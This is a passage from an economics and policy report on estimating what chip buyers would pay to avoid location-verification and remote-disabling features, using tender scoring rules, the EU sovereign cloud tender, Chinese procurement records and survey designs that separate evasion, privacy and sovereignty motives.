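| What does the clause cover? | Location, usage, licences, disabling |
| What does it do? | Forbids the function, requires it, or limits who controls it |
| Who would get the data or control? | Buyer, domestic supplier, foreign supplier, foreign government |
| How binding is it? | Mandatory, scored (with points), or a preference without points |
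| What reason does the buyer give? | Confidentiality, continuity of service, foreign law, none |
| Where does the wording come from? | The buyer, a template, a law |

Two people should code every clause independently, without seeing the bids, and a third should settle their disagreements. When most clauses are irrelevant, raw agreement makes the coding look more reliable than it is. Suppose two coders agree on 180 of 200 clauses (90 per cent), and each marks 40 as relevant. By chance they would agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. Both coders marked only 30 of the 50 clauses that at least one of them marked as relevant, so the coding instructions need more work.

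Finally, the researcher uses the tender's reference number to link each clause to the bids and the award. The difference in price between contracts with and without a clause does not measure WTP. If contracts with a ban on remote disabling cost 8 per cent more per chip and attract two bidders instead of five, the 8 per cent reflects suppliers' costs and weaker competition.

### How a scoring rule implies a price

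Suppose that a ministry gives up to 60 points for price, 10 for hardware that no foreign party can disable and 30 for other qualities. Its price formula is

price points = 60 × lowest bid ÷ bid

A supplier of governed chips bids €10 million, the lowest price, and gets 60 points. A supplier of ungoverned chips, equal in every other way, gets the 10 extra points and so needs only 50 for price to tie. Its highest tying bid b satisfies

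60 × 10 ÷ b = 50

which gives b = €12 million. The rule therefore tolerates a premium of €2 million, an implied WTP of 20 per cent. In general, if price carries P points, the feature's absence earns s points and the governed bid is the lowest, the implied WTP is s ÷ (P − s).

The implied WTP also depends on the lowest bid. If a third supplier with poor hardware bids €8 million, the governed bid gets 48 price points instead of 60. The ungoverned bid then ties with it at a price of €12.63 million, which earns 38 price points, and the implied WTP rises to 26 per cent although the ministry's preferences have not changed.

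Other price formulas change the answer much more. Throughout the table, the governed bid is the lowest, at €10 million, and the ungoverned bid gets 10 more points for quality.

| Rule | Highest tying ungoverned bid | Implied WTP |
|---|---|---|
| 60 × lowest ÷ bid | €12.00m | 20% |
| 60 × (2 − bid ÷ lowest) | €11.67m | 17% |
| 60 × (highest − bid) ÷ (highest − lowest), with a highest bid of €16m | €11.00m | 10% |
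| 60 × (1 − bid ÷ budget), with a budget of €20m | €13.33m | 33% |
| Lowest price per quality point wins; governed bid has 25 points, ungoverned 35 | €14.00m | 40% |

Under the third rule, the result depends on a bid that has no chance of winning. If the highest bid were €13 million rather than €16 million, the implied WTP would fall from 10 to 5 per cent. If there were only two bids, the more expensive one would get no price points, and the ungoverned supplier would lose even if it charged only one euro more.

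Officials probably do not work through this arithmetic every time they set weights. Some probably choose 10 points because it is a round number, without realising that this amounts to offering €2 million. The researcher can show officials the calculation and ask whether they would still keep the 10 points. If they would, the 20 per cent is much better evidence of what the ministry would pay.

### Mandatory clauses, excluded bids and losing bids

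A ministry that forbids remote disabling outright will reject a governed bid at any price, but this doesn't imply that its WTP is infinite. If the ministry expected every supplier to comply at no extra cost, its WTP could be almost zero.

Bids can put a lower or upper limit on the ministry's willingness to pay (WTP). If the ministry knew that governed hardware would cost €10 million and still paid €11.5 million for a bid that met the clause, its WTP was at least 15 per cent. If instead the only compliant bid was €14 million, and the ministry cancelled the tender, dropped the clause and bought governed chips for €10 million, its WTP was below 40 per cent. Cancelled and repeated tenders are therefore worth collecting. The prices of excluded bids would help too, but a buyer that rejects a bid on technical grounds may never open the price offer.

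When a tender uses a scored criterion, analysts can use the losing bids to check whether the points changed the result. Suppose both bids in the ministry's tender get 25 points for other qualities, and the ungoverned supplier bids €11.5 million. It scores 52.2 points for price, 25 for other qualities and 10 for being ungoverned, a total of 87.2. The governed supplier scores 60 for price and 25 for other qualities, a total of 85. Without the 10 points, the ungoverned bid would have lost by 85 to 77.2. The ministry therefore paid 15 per cent more because of the criterion, within the 20 per cent that its rule allowed. If several ungoverned suppliers had competed, the winner might have charged only 3 per cent more, and that premium would have understated what the ministry was ready to pay.

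### The European Commission's sovereign cloud tender

In October 2025 the European Commission opened a tender for cloud services for EU institutions, with an unusually detailed method for scoring bids on their freedom from foreign control. Because the tender was for cloud services rather than chips, the result is not a willingness to pay to avoid governance features. But some of the criteria concern hardware and firmware, and the scoring rule allows the same kind of willingness-to-pay calculation.

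The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) sets out the method, which has two parts. Evaluators first give each bid a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) on each of eight objectives. SEAL-0 means exclusive control from outside the EU, and SEAL-4 means complete EU control with no critical foreign dependencies. According to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, a bid's overall level is its lowest level on any objective, and the minimum in this tender was SEAL-2. A bid at SEAL-3 on seven objectives and SEAL-1 on the eighth would have been rejected, whatever its price.

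Evaluators then calculate a sovereignty score, which helps rank the bids that reach the minimum. For each objective, they divide the bid's points by the maximum and multiply by the objective's weight, then add up the results.

| Objective | Weight | A criterion relevant to chips |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Ability to keep operating despite requests to suspend the service |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Ways for non-EU authorities to compel access to data or systems |
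| Data and AI | 10% | Customer's sole control over encryption |
| Operational | 15% | Ability of EU operators to run the technology without a foreign vendor |
| Supply chain | 20% | Origin and jurisdiction of firmware |
| Technology | 15% | European independence in processors |
| Security and compliance | 10% | EU control over logs and monitoring |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | Reuse and refurbishment of hardware |

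A bid with half marks on the supply chain and full marks on everything else would score 90 per cent. However, the weights do not rank the Commission's concerns, since a concern can have a low weight because a mandatory requirement has dealt with most of it. Legal jurisdiction, for example, counts for only 10 per cent because, according to the framework, other parts of the procedure contain significant legal and security safeguards.

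#### The premium the rule would tolerate

In the award notice, the Publications Office of the EU's *Multiple Sourcing of EU Sovereign IaaS/PaaS Cloud Services* (2026), quality carries 70 per cent of the marks and price 30 per cent. The sovereignty score is part of quality, but the notice includes neither its share nor the price formula, so the premium the buyer would tolerate for sovereignty is a range that depends on assumptions. The table below assumes that price points equal 30 × lowest bid ÷ bid, and that the less sovereign bid is the cheapest.

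| Sovereignty's assumed share of quality | Points available | Premium for a sovereignty score of 90% rather than 60% | Premium for full marks rather than none on resisting suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 14 | 16% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 35 | 54% | 3.0% |

In the middle row, for example, the better bid gains 0.3 × 14 = 4.2 points, so the premium is 4.2 ÷ (30 − 4.2) = 16 per cent. The last column covers only the criterion closest to a kill switch, which is one of six under the strategic objective. With equal weights, it would make up 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5 per cent of the sovereignty score. A provider that a foreign government could easily switch off might fall below SEAL-2, and the Commission would then reject it at any price, so the tiny premiums in this column do not show that the Commission is indifferent to a shutdown.

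#### The award

The European Commission chose four groups of providers. Its *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) reports that three reached SEAL-3: Scaleway, STACKIT, and a partnership of Post Telecom, OVHcloud and CleverCloud. The fourth, led by the Belgian company Proximus, reached only SEAL-2, because it relies partly on Google Cloud technology that EU companies operate. Under the guidance, a SEAL-2 provider that lost access to foreign technology could keep running, but without updates or security patches.

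The Commission was evidently willing to accept some foreign dependence under local operation. The award notice gives no bid prices and no losing bids, so it is unclear how much cheaper or better the Proximus bid had to be. The notice's "final contract value" of €180 million is a ceiling on total spending under all four contracts, though a program collecting prices would probably record it as the winning bid. If an EU agency can choose among the four providers, its later spending on comparable services at each one's prices would show what it pays for a higher level.

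According to the guidance, SEAL-4 is not currently a practical standard because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware. When no bidder can offer a fully European processor, the award cannot show what the Commission would have paid for one. The evaluators also relied on bidders' own declarations, which the guidance says took considerable effort to assess.

Tenders for AI computers would give more direct evidence. The obvious ones to code are those of EuroHPC, the EU body that buys supercomputers for research, and the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission, which arranges access to GPUs. Much of the Gulf's AI hardware goes to state-linked companies such as G42 and Humain, which may negotiate privately. The useful tender clauses would be specific ones, such as a requirement that the machine work indefinitely without contacting the manufacturer, or that the buyer approve every firmware update.

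### China's security objections

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned the chip could be tracked and turned off remotely. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody remote access or control. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law.

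The regulator objected to functions that Nvidia says do not exist, partly because American politicians had proposed them. A buyer's aversion may therefore depend on what it suspects as well as what the chip does. This is a problem for any study that compares chips with and without governance features, since a Chinese buyer may not believe that any American chip lacks them.

A few months later, the government went further and told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The report's two anonymous sources did not know whether the guidance covered the whole country.

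Like any mandatory clause, the ban does not state a price, but the 30 per cent threshold suggests that officials considered cost. Suppose that replacing the foreign chips would cost $2 million at one data centre and $30 million at another of the same size that is nearly finished. If officials ordered the first replacement and waived the second, they valued having only Chinese chips in a data centre of that size at between $2 million and $30 million. A list of the case-by-case decisions, with the cost of each replacement, would narrow that range.

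#### Security and industrial policy

The ban also creates customers for Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers. Beijing may sincerely fear American control and also welcome the extra sales, but some details fit one motive better than the other. The ban covers chips from AMD and Intel as well, although the summons concerned Nvidia's H20. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that in early 2026 Beijing was considering requiring buyers to purchase a quota of domestic chips with every order of Nvidia's H200. Buying a Huawei chip as well does not make an H200 any harder to track, so the quota looks mainly like industrial policy, though it would also serve sovereignty by reducing China's dependence on American suppliers in the long run.

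The European Commission's framework also mixes economic benefits with protection from foreign control. Under strategic sovereignty, it rewards investment, jobs and value creation within the EU, none of which stops a foreign government from disabling a chip.

The sum of motives set out earlier, W = pL + C + S + B, has no term for helping local industry. An analyst who attributes a ban on foreign chips entirely to sovereignty will count that benefit in S and overestimate S. One way to tell the two motives apart is to check whether the rules depend on a chip's functions rather than its origin. If officials would accept a foreign chip after an independent laboratory had found no way to disable it, security is the more likely reason. If they would still refuse it, or would accept a domestic chip that can be disabled remotely, they probably care more about who makes the chip.

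### Procurement records that seek banned chips

While the central government discouraged American chips, other parts of the Chinese state kept asking for them. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. Hundreds were requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware. In May 2025 a military laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100s, and a July request, made in the same month as the summons, was for a server with H20s. In many other documents the military required domestic technology, and the researchers could not tell how many American chips it actually uses.

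The Wire China reported that the research firm WireScreen examined more than 3,800 military tenders from 2019 to 2025 and counted 540 requests for specific chip models, nearly half of them for Nvidia's A100 and A800. Reuters found that dozens of universities and research institutes had bought or tried to buy H200s. Some purchases went through. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers with sanctioned Nvidia* reports that the Harbin Institute of Technology bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025.

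For these buyers, the chips' performance and software evidently outweighed any fear of American control. But their requests, like the grey-market prices, are weak evidence of how buyers view governance features, because none is compulsory on these chips. The same buyers might still refuse an H100 that reported its location.

Chip prices are also hard to work out from the records. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by the Washington research group C4ADS, found at least 56 restricted chips worth 11.9 million yuan in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. That averages about 213,000 yuan a chip, more than a whole A100 server cost on the grey market in late 2025. The average may combine very different chips or include other equipment. C4ADS notes that buyers often hide the chips in large orders for many products.

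Coders who rely on a tender's wording can conclude the opposite of what the buyer wants. Live in the Future summarises a study by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, of tenders from at least seven Chinese institutions. Several tenders asked for "domestic chips" but specified 141 gigabytes of memory, which matches Nvidia's H200 and, according to the summary, no Chinese chip in production. A keyword search would count such a tender as a rejection of foreign hardware. Coders can also make the opposite mistake by assuming that every deal included the supplier's usual products. The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partners had won bids to supply organisations on an American blacklist, but the records did not show that each deal included Nvidia products.

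A researcher could look for an effect of the summons by comparing requests for the H20 with requests for the A100 before and after 31 July 2025, since the regulator named only the H20. A fall in both could reflect industrial policy or a general turn away from American hardware. A fall might also mean that buyers had become more discreet. If they wrote "domestic chip" instead of "H20" and left the memory requirement unchanged, a count of model names would show a fall in demand even though demand had not changed.

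### Copied clauses, legal duties and missing buyers

Officials often write a tender by editing an old one. Suppose 120 tenders ban remote access, and 90 of them copy the wording from a ministry's template. The 120 clauses then reflect at most 31 independent decisions, one by the template's author and one by each of the 30 buyers who wrote their own clause. Text-comparison software can find the copies. A buyer who strengthens the standard clause, or insists on it when bidders complain, gives better evidence of wanting the ban than one who leaves the clause unchanged.

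The Commission's framework will make such copying more common, because the Commission encourages all organisations to use it and supplies a calculator with suggested scores. Buyers can change those scores, and the researcher should record whether they did, because an unchanged 20 per cent for the supply chain may reflect only the Commission's judgement.

A clause required by law does not reveal the buyer's own willingness to pay. A hospital may have to reject foreign remote access even if its managers would accept it for a 1 per cent discount. If the law binds hospitals but not universities, the universities' clauses are more informative, though universities and hospitals may differ in other ways. The hospital's clause still matters for a sales forecast, because a supplier that cannot meet it loses the order whether the law or the hospital's own preference is behind it.

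Private buyers are mostly missing from tender data. Neoclouds, which Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement targets, negotiate their purchases directly, and smugglers' front companies have every reason not to advertise. Exovera did find Chinese government-affiliated and military institutions seeking restricted Nvidia chips in public tenders, presumably because they had little fear of American prosecutors. But these institutions are the end users, and the middlemen who buy the chips abroad and would have to defeat a location check don't issue tenders.

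### How well tenders separate motives

Tenders can be better evidence than market prices of whether a buyer cares about privacy or sovereignty, because their clauses specify who must not have data or control. A buyer that lets a domestic auditor keep location records but not a foreign manufacturer is mainly concerned with sovereignty. A buyer that lets no one outside the organisation see its usage records is more likely to be protecting confidential work.

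If the buyer scores the two concerns separately, an analyst can estimate the willingness to pay for each. Under the 60-point formula, 6 points for hardware that no foreign party can disable imply a willingness to pay of 6 ÷ 54 = 11.1 per cent, and 3 points for keeping usage records private imply 3 ÷ 57 = 5.3 per cent. A bid with both advantages could cost 9 ÷ 51 = 17.6 per cent more than a bid with neither, slightly above the sum of 16.4 per cent. This difference arises because the price formula is nonlinear, so it is not evidence that the two motives interact.

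Evasion is much harder to detect from a tender's wording. No buyer awards points for help in breaking export rules, and a laboratory that wants to hide a forbidden project can demand "protection against foreign remote access" in the same words as a health ministry. The hardware a buyer orders is better evidence than the reasons it gives. A Chinese military unit that asks for H100s is seeking chips it may not lawfully have, so any later demand that its hardware never report its location would be at least partly evasive. A German hospital could make the same demand without having any rule to evade.

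## Testing whether the motive is evasion, privacy or sovereignty

A researcher can test buyers' motives by changing one consequence of a governance feature at a time and observing which buyers stop objecting. For example, a smuggler and a health ministry may pay the same premium for chips without the feature, but they would react differently if it were redesigned so that it could no longer reveal that a chip had been diverted.

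### Lin's experiment

*Valuing intrinsic and instrumental preferences for privacy* (Lin 2022) took this approach with American consumers. An intrinsic preference is a taste for privacy regardless of what anyone does with the data. An instrumental preference comes from an expected loss, as when a risky driver refuses an insurer's tracking device because it would raise the premium. The average intrinsic value was $0.14 to $2.37 per item of personal data, according to both the published abstract and a draft with the same title (Lin 2021), which describes the design in full.

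In the first stage, participants answered what looked like ordinary market research from the University of Chicago. They chose between smartwatches, rated how likely they were to buy a digital device within three months, and gave their income, number of children and other details. They could decline any question, but didn't yet know that a company would ask for their answers. Lin therefore knew most of these details even about people who later refused to share them. In the second stage, a fictitious smartwatch maker asked for the data, and participants ticked the items they would share.

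Participants earned chances to win a gift card. In one group, each item shared added one percentage point to the chance of winning, whatever the item revealed. The average card was worth $33, so an item earned about 33 cents. In the other group, the company also rewarded people who looked like good customers: data showing a high income or an intention to buy raised the chance of winning, and data showing the opposite lowered it. Each step up in income or intention was worth two percentage points. Choices in the first group measure the intrinsic preference alone, and the difference between the groups measures the instrumental one. Lin also varied the value of the card to express both preferences in dollars.

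Of the 4,142 people who started, 3,406 reached the second stage. Lin kept 2,583 after removing duplicates and people who rushed. Most early dropouts left before or during the smartwatch questions, so boredom probably explains more of the losses than worries about privacy.

In the model, a participant shares an item if

payment > c + (T₀ − T₁)

where c is the intrinsic preference, T₀ is what the participant expects to receive after withholding the item, and T₁ is what the participant expects after revealing it. T₀ and T₁ leave out the fixed payment for sharing. Lin estimated the model as a logit, letting c vary with participants' characteristics, and converted c to dollars by dividing by the effect of money on choices. The main estimates cover participants who had to opt in to sharing.

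| Item | Shared without payment | Shared with payment | Mean intrinsic value | Value at the 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 70% | $0.14 | $2.19 |
| Postcode | 41% | 63% | $0.99 | $2.92 |
| Purchase intent | 43% | 54% | $1.83 | $5.08 |
| Income | 36% | 56% | $1.87 | $3.82 |
| Children | 29% | 53% | $2.37 | $4.31 |

(The sharing rates come from the group without instrumental incentives.)

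Lin concludes that participants understood the incentives correctly on average. In the model, they thought each step was worth an estimated 2.12 percentage points for income and 1.94 for purchase intent, close to the true 2. But the 95 per cent interval for income ran from 0.11 to 3.99, so the data are also consistent with participants almost ignoring the incentive or thinking it was twice its true size.

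### Why refusal is a poor sign of something to hide

Lin calls people "low types" if revealing the truth about themselves would cost them money. If nobody valued privacy for its own sake, the people who withheld data would mostly be low types. But people who would gain money by revealing the truth may also withhold data if they value privacy enough. Suppose a company pays $2 for income data, then adds $1 if the person is rich and deducts $1 if the person is poor. A poor person who values privacy itself at $1.50 refuses, because the lost privacy and the deduction together cost $2.50, more than the $2 payment. A rich person who values privacy at $3.50 also refuses, because the cost is still $2.50 after the $1 bonus. The equivalent case in Lin's 2020 slides is a safe driver who dislikes sharing location data.

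The income data showed a similar pattern. Wealthier participants gained more from sharing but also valued privacy more for its own sake, and the average income in the shared data did not differ significantly from the true average (p = 0.29). The results for purchase intent were closer to the usual suspicion that people who refuse to share have something to hide. People who didn't plan to buy withheld more, although the result fell just short of the conventional significance threshold (p = 0.065). How much a refusal reveals therefore depends on the kind of data, and neither result is strong enough to apply to chips without a new test.

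Lin also derives what the answer depends on. If the two preferences are unrelated, the correlation between a person's total aversion and the instrumental part of it is

σ_t ÷ √(σ_t² + σ_c²)

where σ_t and σ_c are the standard deviations of the instrumental and intrinsic parts. For chips, σ_t can stand for the evasion motive and σ_c for everything else. Suppose that one buyer in 20 is an evader, and that other reasons for aversion vary with a standard deviation of 6 per cent of the chip's price. At the prices of late 2025, a smuggler would have paid 12 per cent to avoid a location check in the earlier example. That makes σ_t 2.6 points and the correlation 0.40. At October 2026 prices the smuggler would have paid 45 per cent, and the correlation is 0.85. A high WTP is thus a much better sign of evasion when smuggling is very profitable.

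Even then, refusals may be better evidence about groups than about individuals. Lin simulated a company that used the shared data to set smartwatch prices for each customer. When the company also took into account who had refused, its average price moved from $179 to $194, close to the ideal $199. Yet this recovered only about 2 per cent of the lost profit, because the refusers differed so much. An export-control agency that knew only which buyers had refused governed chips would have a similar problem.

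### Changing the consequences for chip buyers

Lin's intrinsic and instrumental preferences don't correspond to the three motives. Companies rarely value privacy for its own sake, as people do. A drug company hides its usage records because a competitor could profit from them, so its motive is as instrumental as that of a smuggler hiding a chip's location. Lin's design is still useful for a chip study because it holds the disclosed data constant and varies the consequences of disclosing it.

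For example, every respondent could consider a chip that reports its city to the manufacturer once a day. Half would be told that the owner of a chip found in a forbidden country pays a fine of $15,000, and the other half would be told that the fine is $45,000. Suppose the first group wants an average discount of 5 per cent and the second wants 7 per cent. If the relationship is linear, each $15,000 of fine adds one percentage point, and the discount with no fine would be 4 per cent.

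Asking directly about a fine of zero would be simpler, but respondents might not believe it. Lin makes the same point about a supermarket that promises not to use its customers' data for business, since customers may expect it to do so anyway. Lin suggests the method described above, varying the consequences and extrapolating, which assumes that people give equal weight to each dollar of consequence.

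The 4 per cent would still include some evasion, because a smuggler also stands to lose the chip and the resale profit. Conversely, honest buyers who fear a false alarm will also object more as the fine grows. The survey should therefore state how often the check makes mistakes and ideally vary that rate too.

### Splitting a feature into parts

Fines mainly affect the evasion motive. To separate privacy from sovereignty, the researcher has to break the feature into parts. The most important are how precise the information is, who receives it, who holds the key that controls the chip, and whether anyone can disable the chip.

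The survey can easily vary how precisely the chip reports its location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a location check built into a chip could reveal only the chip's general location. The check could also give just a yes or no to whether the chip is in an approved country. Such coarse checks would not suit every buyer, since chips near the border of a restricted country may need unusually accurate ones, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). The survey must also explain what happens when a chip doesn't reply, because timing checks work only once someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes. Without that explanation, a smuggler who plans to keep the chips offline might show no aversion to the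 check.

Researchers could realistically use Nvidia's existing software to vary who receives a chip's readings. According to NVIDIA's *fleet intelligence agent*, the program on the customer's machines can write its readings to local files or send them to a remote destination that supports a common data format. A researcher could pay firms to run it for a month and choose at random whether the readings stay on site, go to a domestic auditor or go to Nvidia. No outsider could check the readings that stay on site, so that group would show the operating burden alone. Nvidia would still have some role whoever receives the readings, because its own service verifies the signed evidence that a chip is genuine and unaltered.

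The researcher should also hold constant what the recipient may do with the data. In *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, an experiment at Cornell University, participants took a personality test and then stated the lowest price at which they would release their named results to strangers. The experiment compared release to one recipient, to 30 recipients, and to one recipient who could profit by selling the results on. People were less willing to share when the recipient could profit, and the larger number of people seeing the data did not explain the difference. A chip buyer might likewise prefer a domestic auditor to Nvidia because the auditor has no commercial use for the data, and the researcher would mistake this for a concern about sovereignty.

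Whoever holds the key that signs licences or shutdown commands controls the chip, even if someone else receives the data it reports. A tool can also disclose data without giving anyone control of the chip. Nvidia, for example, says its tool cannot change how a GPU is set up or operates. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes a chip that enforces export controls without having to report to anyone, because it works out its own location and restricts itself where the controls apply.

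The motives predict different reactions to these changes.

| Change to the feature | Evasion motive | Privacy motive | Sovereignty motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports reveal only the country | Aversion stays | Aversion falls | Aversion stays while a foreign party can disable the chip |
| The buyer's government holds the key and must report diversion | Stays | Stays while the same records leave the company | Falls |
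| Nobody can disable the chip | Falls a little | Stays | Falls |
| The chip sends no reports but stops working in forbidden countries | Stays | Falls | Depends on who writes the list of countries |
| The reports are as detailed but cannot reveal diversion | Falls | Stays | Stays |

Without the duty to report diversion, an evader might welcome a sympathetic government as keyholder and be mistaken for a buyer who cares about sovereignty. This is a practical concern, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. Even with the duty, the test cannot classify a government that wants the chips for forbidden research, since its evasion and sovereignty motives overlap.

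### Three buyers who each want 8 per cent

Suppose the full feature sends each chip's exact location and usage records to a foreign manufacturer, which can disable the chip if its government orders it to. A drug company, a health ministry and a reseller each want an 8 per cent discount to accept it. The researcher then offers each buyer three other versions, changing one thing at a time.

| Version | Drug company | Health ministry | Reseller |
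|---|---|---|---|
| Full feature | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Reports reveal only the country | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| Own government holds the key and must report diversion | 8% | 1% | 8% |
| Equally detailed reports that cannot reveal diversion | 8% | 8% | 1% |

The drug company's 7-point drop measures its privacy motive, the ministry's drop measures its sovereignty motive and the reseller's measures its evasion motive. The remaining 1 per cent is due to the operating burden. Real buyers will have smaller drops in several rows, and the researcher can add those up only if the motives do not affect one another's size.

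Averages would hide the differences between buyers. The mean is 8 per cent in the first row and 5.7 per cent in every other row, as it would be if all three buyers were identical and cared equally about all three motives. Each buyer therefore has to judge every version, in random order. The Cornell experiment had participants judge several conditions for a similar reason. People's data differ, so comparing one person's answers with each other is more informative than comparing them with another person's.

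Individual buyers are still hard to classify. If each buyer's figure for each version has a standard error of 3 points, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 4.2. A researcher who calls a buyer an evader when the last version lowers the figure by more than 3.5 points will misclassify about a fifth of buyers. Among 200 buyers of whom 20 are evaders, the rule would flag about 16 evaders and 37 others. An official who used it to choose firms to investigate would therefore mostly investigate innocent ones, but the method can still estimate the share of evaders after a correction for these errors.

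A clever reseller can also defeat the test by giving the same answers as the drug company. Survey respondents face no penalty for falsely claiming that they would accept a country-only check, and a smuggler who thinks about the question will see which answer looks innocent. The test then underestimates the share of evaders and overestimates the share of privacy-minded buyers. If a list experiment in the same population finds many more rule-breakers than this test finds evaders, such copying is a likely reason.

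Real orders make it risky for a smuggler to imitate a legitimate buyer, because a working country check can expose the smuggling. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that chip designers experiment with location checks on chips at particularly high risk of diversion. A manufacturer could do this by offering a random half of the customers for those chips a check that reveals only the country, and the rest the full feature. Customers who would order with the country-only check but not with the full feature probably object to the extra detail. Those who would order with neither could be evaders, although they might also have found a better price elsewhere.

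### Exposure to export rules

Buyers can less easily disguise evasion as concern for privacy or sovereignty when the evidence doesn't come from their answers. If buyers dislike governance features because they want to evade export rules, those with more opportunity or reason to break the rules should want a larger discount on chips with the features. The researcher can score each buyer's opportunity and reason from company registers and trade records before the survey begins, so that neither the buyers' answers nor the results can influence the score.

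A researcher can take measures from the American rule of November 2026. One is the buyer's location, since exports of advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries now need a licence. Another is whether the buyer is owned by a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in "Country Group D:5". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this group is made up of countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The researcher can also record whether the buyer resells hardware. Ownership records should date from before 16 November, when the rule became public, because some firms may have reorganised since then to avoid it.

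Suppose 40 exposed buyers want an average discount of 9 per cent to accept a location check, and 120 others want 6 per cent. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the difference is

8 × √(1/40 + 1/120) = 1.5 percentage points

and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 5.9 points.

But exposure to American rules also gives honest buyers a reason to resent American control. Richard Rudometkin, the hardware executive who was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence, told Martin that the November rules risked "vilifying an entire region". His company's Malaysian customers had passed background checks and now faced another layer of compliance. So a Malaysian university with no intention of smuggling could easily want a larger discount than an Irish one.

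Comparing companies from the same country helps separate evasion from concerns about sovereignty. Two Malaysian-owned companies probably feel much the same about Washington, but one that resells hardware has more opportunity to divert it than one that runs every chip itself. Comparing American and Malaysian companies in Malaysia would be less useful, because buyers with American headquarters have less reason to fear American control and are also exempt from the rule's country licence if exporters meet reporting requirements.

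The rule allows a better comparison for usage meters because its licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in online shops. Two data centres in the same country might both serve Chinese customers, one running shop recommendations and the other training large AI models without a licence. Both have reason to worry about American interference, but a usage meter would reveal a violation only at the second. If the second wants a much larger discount to accept a meter, evasion is a more likely explanation than sovereignty. There may be too few such pairs for a precise estimate. Records of AI training may also be more valuable to competitors than records of shop recommendations, so privacy could explain some of the difference.

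### A placebo feature

A placebo governance feature would reveal as much about a buyer's business as the real one, to the same recipient, but could not expose a violation. A buyer who objects only to disclosure should dislike both equally.

For a location check, the placebo might report a site's total power use and how busy its chips are. Nvidia's program already collects readings of this kind. The reports would leave out serial numbers and pass through a relay that removes network addresses, so the recipient couldn't tell where the chips were. The researcher would first need to match the two features, for example by adjusting the detail in the placebo until buyers with almost no opportunity to break export rules, such as American hospitals, object to both about equally.

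Combining the placebo with the exposure scores deals with part of the sovereignty problem.

| Average discount wanted | Location check | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed buyers | 9% | 5% | 4 points |
| Other buyers | 6% | 5% | 1 point |

Compared with the placebo, the location check raises the discount by 3 points more among exposed buyers than among the others. If resentment of American control explained the gap, exposed buyers should want a larger discount for the placebo too, because the same American company would receive the reports. If they had wanted 8 per cent for the placebo, the location check would add 1 point in both groups and there would be no sign of evasion. Some of the 3 points may still reflect honest buyers' worry about false alarms, which do more harm in a country where exports already need a licence.

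The placebo works only if buyers believe the description. A drug company that thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a country-only chip secretly sends full usage records would want 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 per cent to accept it, rather than 1 per cent. If it were certain of the deception, it would want 8 per cent for every version. A reseller who suspected that the placebo could reveal locations would also want 8 per cent for every version. A buyer who does so could therefore be either an evader or an honest buyer who doesn't believe the descriptions, and Chinese officials' suspicions about the H20 suggest that such distrust is common in at least one large market.

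The researcher can ask respondents how likely they think it is that each version does more than its description says, but varying the strength of the assurance would be more informative. Nvidia has published the code of its program so that others can audit it, but the code doesn't show what the chip's firmware could do. If an independent laboratory has tested a country-only design and confirmed that it sends only the country, the researcher can tell a random half of the respondents about the result before they answer and the others afterwards. The news should reduce the discount that a distrustful drug company wants, but it shouldn't affect the discount that a reseller wants, because the reseller is worried that the check works exactly as described.

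### Checking against audits and prosecutions

In the first stage, Lin recorded the facts about most people who later refused to share them. Chip studies have no such stage, because surveys can't reveal where a smuggler's chips are. Later audits could supply some of the missing facts. Nvidia told Martin's publication, CRN, that it would continue visiting customers after delivery to check that products "remain where they are permitted to be". If Nvidia's or the government's auditors found that buyers with a high estimated evasion motive were missing more chips than other buyers, this would support the estimates much more than another survey could.

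The researcher should deposit the estimates with a third party before any audit. Suppose auditors then visit all 200 buyers in a study and find violations at 6 of the 20 with the highest evasion estimates (30 per cent) and at 9 of the other 180 (5 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the high group would be wide, about 12 to 54 per cent, because the group is so small, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a large difference between the groups.

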